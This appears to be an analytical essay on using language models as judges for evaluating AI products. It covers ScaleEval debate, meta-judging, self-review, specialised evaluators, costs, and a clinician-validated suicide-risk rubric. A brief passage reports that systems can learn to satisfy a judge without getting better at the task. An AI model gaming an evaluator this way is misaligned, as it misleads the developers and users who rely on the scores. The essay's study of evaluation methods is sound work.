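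Specialists also cost more per hour than generalists. A generalist can often tell whether two doses match, but rating an extraction without a reference takes someone who understands the paper. If a specialist costs four times as much per hour and does everything except the matching, the two methods cost the same at 24 checks instead of 33.

The model does not account for differences in trust. A team that checks monthly would spend 140 extra hours to get the kind of improvement that references produced in *No Free Labels*, which is probably worth it for drug doses but not for summaries.

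### Attempts to get all three

Several groups have tried to make judges trustworthy with fewer human ratings. *Can Large Language Models be Trusted for Evaluation?* (Chern et al., 2024) proposed ScaleEval, which replaces most of the human ratings in a meta-evaluation with a debate among three models. Each model compares two answers independently, then reads the others' reasons and can change its verdict. A person decides only if the models still disagree after the debate. The resulting verdicts are the standard for testing other judges.

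To test the debate method, seven students with relevant knowledge judged answers on brainstorming, coding, mathematics and writing. ScaleEval's verdicts matched theirs 76% of the time on average, compared with 65% for GPT-4 Turbo alone. ScaleEval's agreement ranged from 60% to 87%, depending on the task and the models compared. But a person settled some of ScaleEval's verdicts, which may explain part of the improvement. GPT-3.5 Turbo also took part in debates about its own answers. Chern and colleagues then used ScaleEval's verdicts to rank individual judges. GPT-4 Turbo came first, but it had helped to reach those verdicts.

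Later evidence on debate is mostly discouraging. Feng and colleagues had copies of one model debate in different roles, such as critic and scientist. With a small Qwen model, debate raised the share of easy pairs that received contradictory verdicts from 13% to 33%. A larger Qwen model also got worse on easy pairs, though it improved on hard ones. Panels that combined the verdicts of different models without a debate were slightly more consistent than their best member. ScaleEval's debaters were also different models, which may have helped.

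Another approach is to have models judge other models' verdicts. Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira (2026), in *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models*, describe a system in which several models scored judgements and discarded those below a threshold. This raised precision by over 15%, but the test used only 350 judgements, and somebody still has to decide the discarded cases. In another system, one model wrote answers, judged them, judged its own judgements and trained on the results. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.4%, but its gains in agreement with people shrank in later rounds. Silva and colleagues conclude that adding layers of models has limited value because the models have similar biases and mostly check consistency rather than truth.

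Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, had six models review their own verdicts on 534 items that one person had labelled. Nearly every combination of model and prompt became less accurate, although the loss for GPT-4o was tiny. Self-review is the weakest form of model-based review, so a different reviewer might do better. But agreement between the judge and the reviewer would still not show that the verdict was right. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses the term "meta-evaluation drift" for stacked judges that become consistent with each other while diverging from human judgement.

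Elicit suggests training a model for one evaluation task, which should raise trust but reduce flexibility. It tried this with Atla, a company that makes evaluator models, but found its own prompted judges reliable enough. Atla now offers a general-purpose evaluator, Selene 1. Atla reports that Selene 1 outperformed models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 11 benchmarks, but those models are old.

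Specialised judges are less flexible than general ones. In Biskupski and Kleber's tests, Granite 3 Guardian, a model for detecting harmful content, beat a general model of similar size on four of six kinds of undesirable output. But all five specialised models they tested did worse than the general model on average. The gain in trust is less certain. Feng and colleagues found that five of six trained judges contradicted themselves less often than the models they came from. The best of the six still contradicted itself on 44% of hard pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *JudgePanel* (2026) likewise found that specialised judges do not consistently outperform general models.

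Training therefore seems most useful for making a small, cheap judge better. People still have to rate the product's own answers to show whether the training worked. They also have to repeat this check, because Singh and colleagues found that trained judges become less accurate on newer systems' answers.

### Whether the trade-off will last

Elicit concludes that LLM-based evaluation offers "a nice way out of the tradeoff". The cost of repeat runs supports this. Feng and colleagues estimate that a judge can make 19,500 comparisons in under an hour for less than $7, while people would cost about $82,000. Dev and colleagues found that a judge with a single rubric prompt sometimes matched or beat non-expert graders at under a thousandth of the cost. More elaborate methods, such as splitting the rubric into weighted parts, did worse. The comparison used expert grades as the standard, so it is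 evidence for replacing only non-experts, and only three non-experts graded each of its two sets. Dev and colleagues still advise developers to validate a judge against domain experts before using it.

Chehbouni and colleagues treat the scalability and low cost of judges as assumptions that need testing. On scale, they object that developers now use language models to create training data, judge it and evaluate the result, so systems can learn to satisfy a judge without getting better at the task. On cost, they accept that judges are usually cheaper than people, but compare them with Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Researchers once praised it as cheap and scalable, but the quality of its data later declined. They also list harms that aren't included in a developer's bill, including crowdworkers' lost income and the environmental impact of running large judges.

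The objection about training applies most directly to companies that train models, but a product team that keeps revising its system to raise the judge's score runs a similar risk. The Mechanical Turk comparison is more a warning than evidence about judges. A fixed model version doesn't change the way a pool of workers does, though a vendor's upgrade can have a similar effect, as MagicSchool discovered.

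Elicit's account also contains more of a trade-off than its conclusion suggests. References and task-trained evaluators both reduce flexibility, and a team has to repeat the meta-evaluation whenever it changes the judge. LLM judges have removed the need to pay a person for every answer, which greatly weakens the conflict between trust and scale. The conflict between trust and flexibility is harder to resolve, because the most trustworthy judges still depend on human work that applies only to particular questions. Better judges will need less of this work, but the products they grade will improve too. As long as a judge is no more accurate than the product it grades, it can at most halve the number of human ratings needed for an unbiased score.

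### Choosing an evaluator

A reference-based judge that is also given the paper is the best choice for data extraction, as in the ashwagandha example. Elicit asks the same standard questions about many papers, so the effort of writing references is spread over years of use. For questions that users write themselves, nobody can prepare a reference in advance, so a reference-free judge with access to the paper is more practical.

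Elicit still uses human comparisons for its strongest claims. To show that its software is as reliable as people, it cites a randomised trial on 5,100 data points, in which the software's 1.0% rate of made-up information matched that of experienced reviewers. It also now reports 96% accuracy in extracting methods, participants and interventions.

A reference-free judge with meta-evaluation works better for summaries of abstracts, because users' queries vary and good summaries differ. Writing a rubric for every query would take too much work, but rubrics could be worthwhile for a few dozen common queries that the team tests after every change.

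In a safety test, a missed failure can do far more harm than a false alarm. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) validated a rubric judge for conversations between chatbots and people who may be at risk of suicide. Language models played ten fictional users in 90 conversations with three chatbots. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (similar to kappa), was 0.77 among the clinicians and 0.81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus.

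These figures don't justify letting the judge run alone, because the four judge models recognised only 77% to 85% of the cases in which the clinicians saw a high potential for harm. *VERA-MH* (2026), which describes the test, credits narrower questions and a clearer structure with helping judges agree with clinicians. Such changes also require new ratings, and Bentley and colleagues note that their results apply to an earlier version of the test.

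In the safest arrangement, clinicians write the rubric, the judge checks every version of the chatbot, and clinicians read all the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest before release. Suppose 200 of 1,000 conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It flags 200 conversations and passes 800, of which 40 are harmful. A clinician who reads 100 of the passed conversations will find about five harmful ones, enough to show that the judge misses some, but clinicians would have to read all 800 to find all 40.
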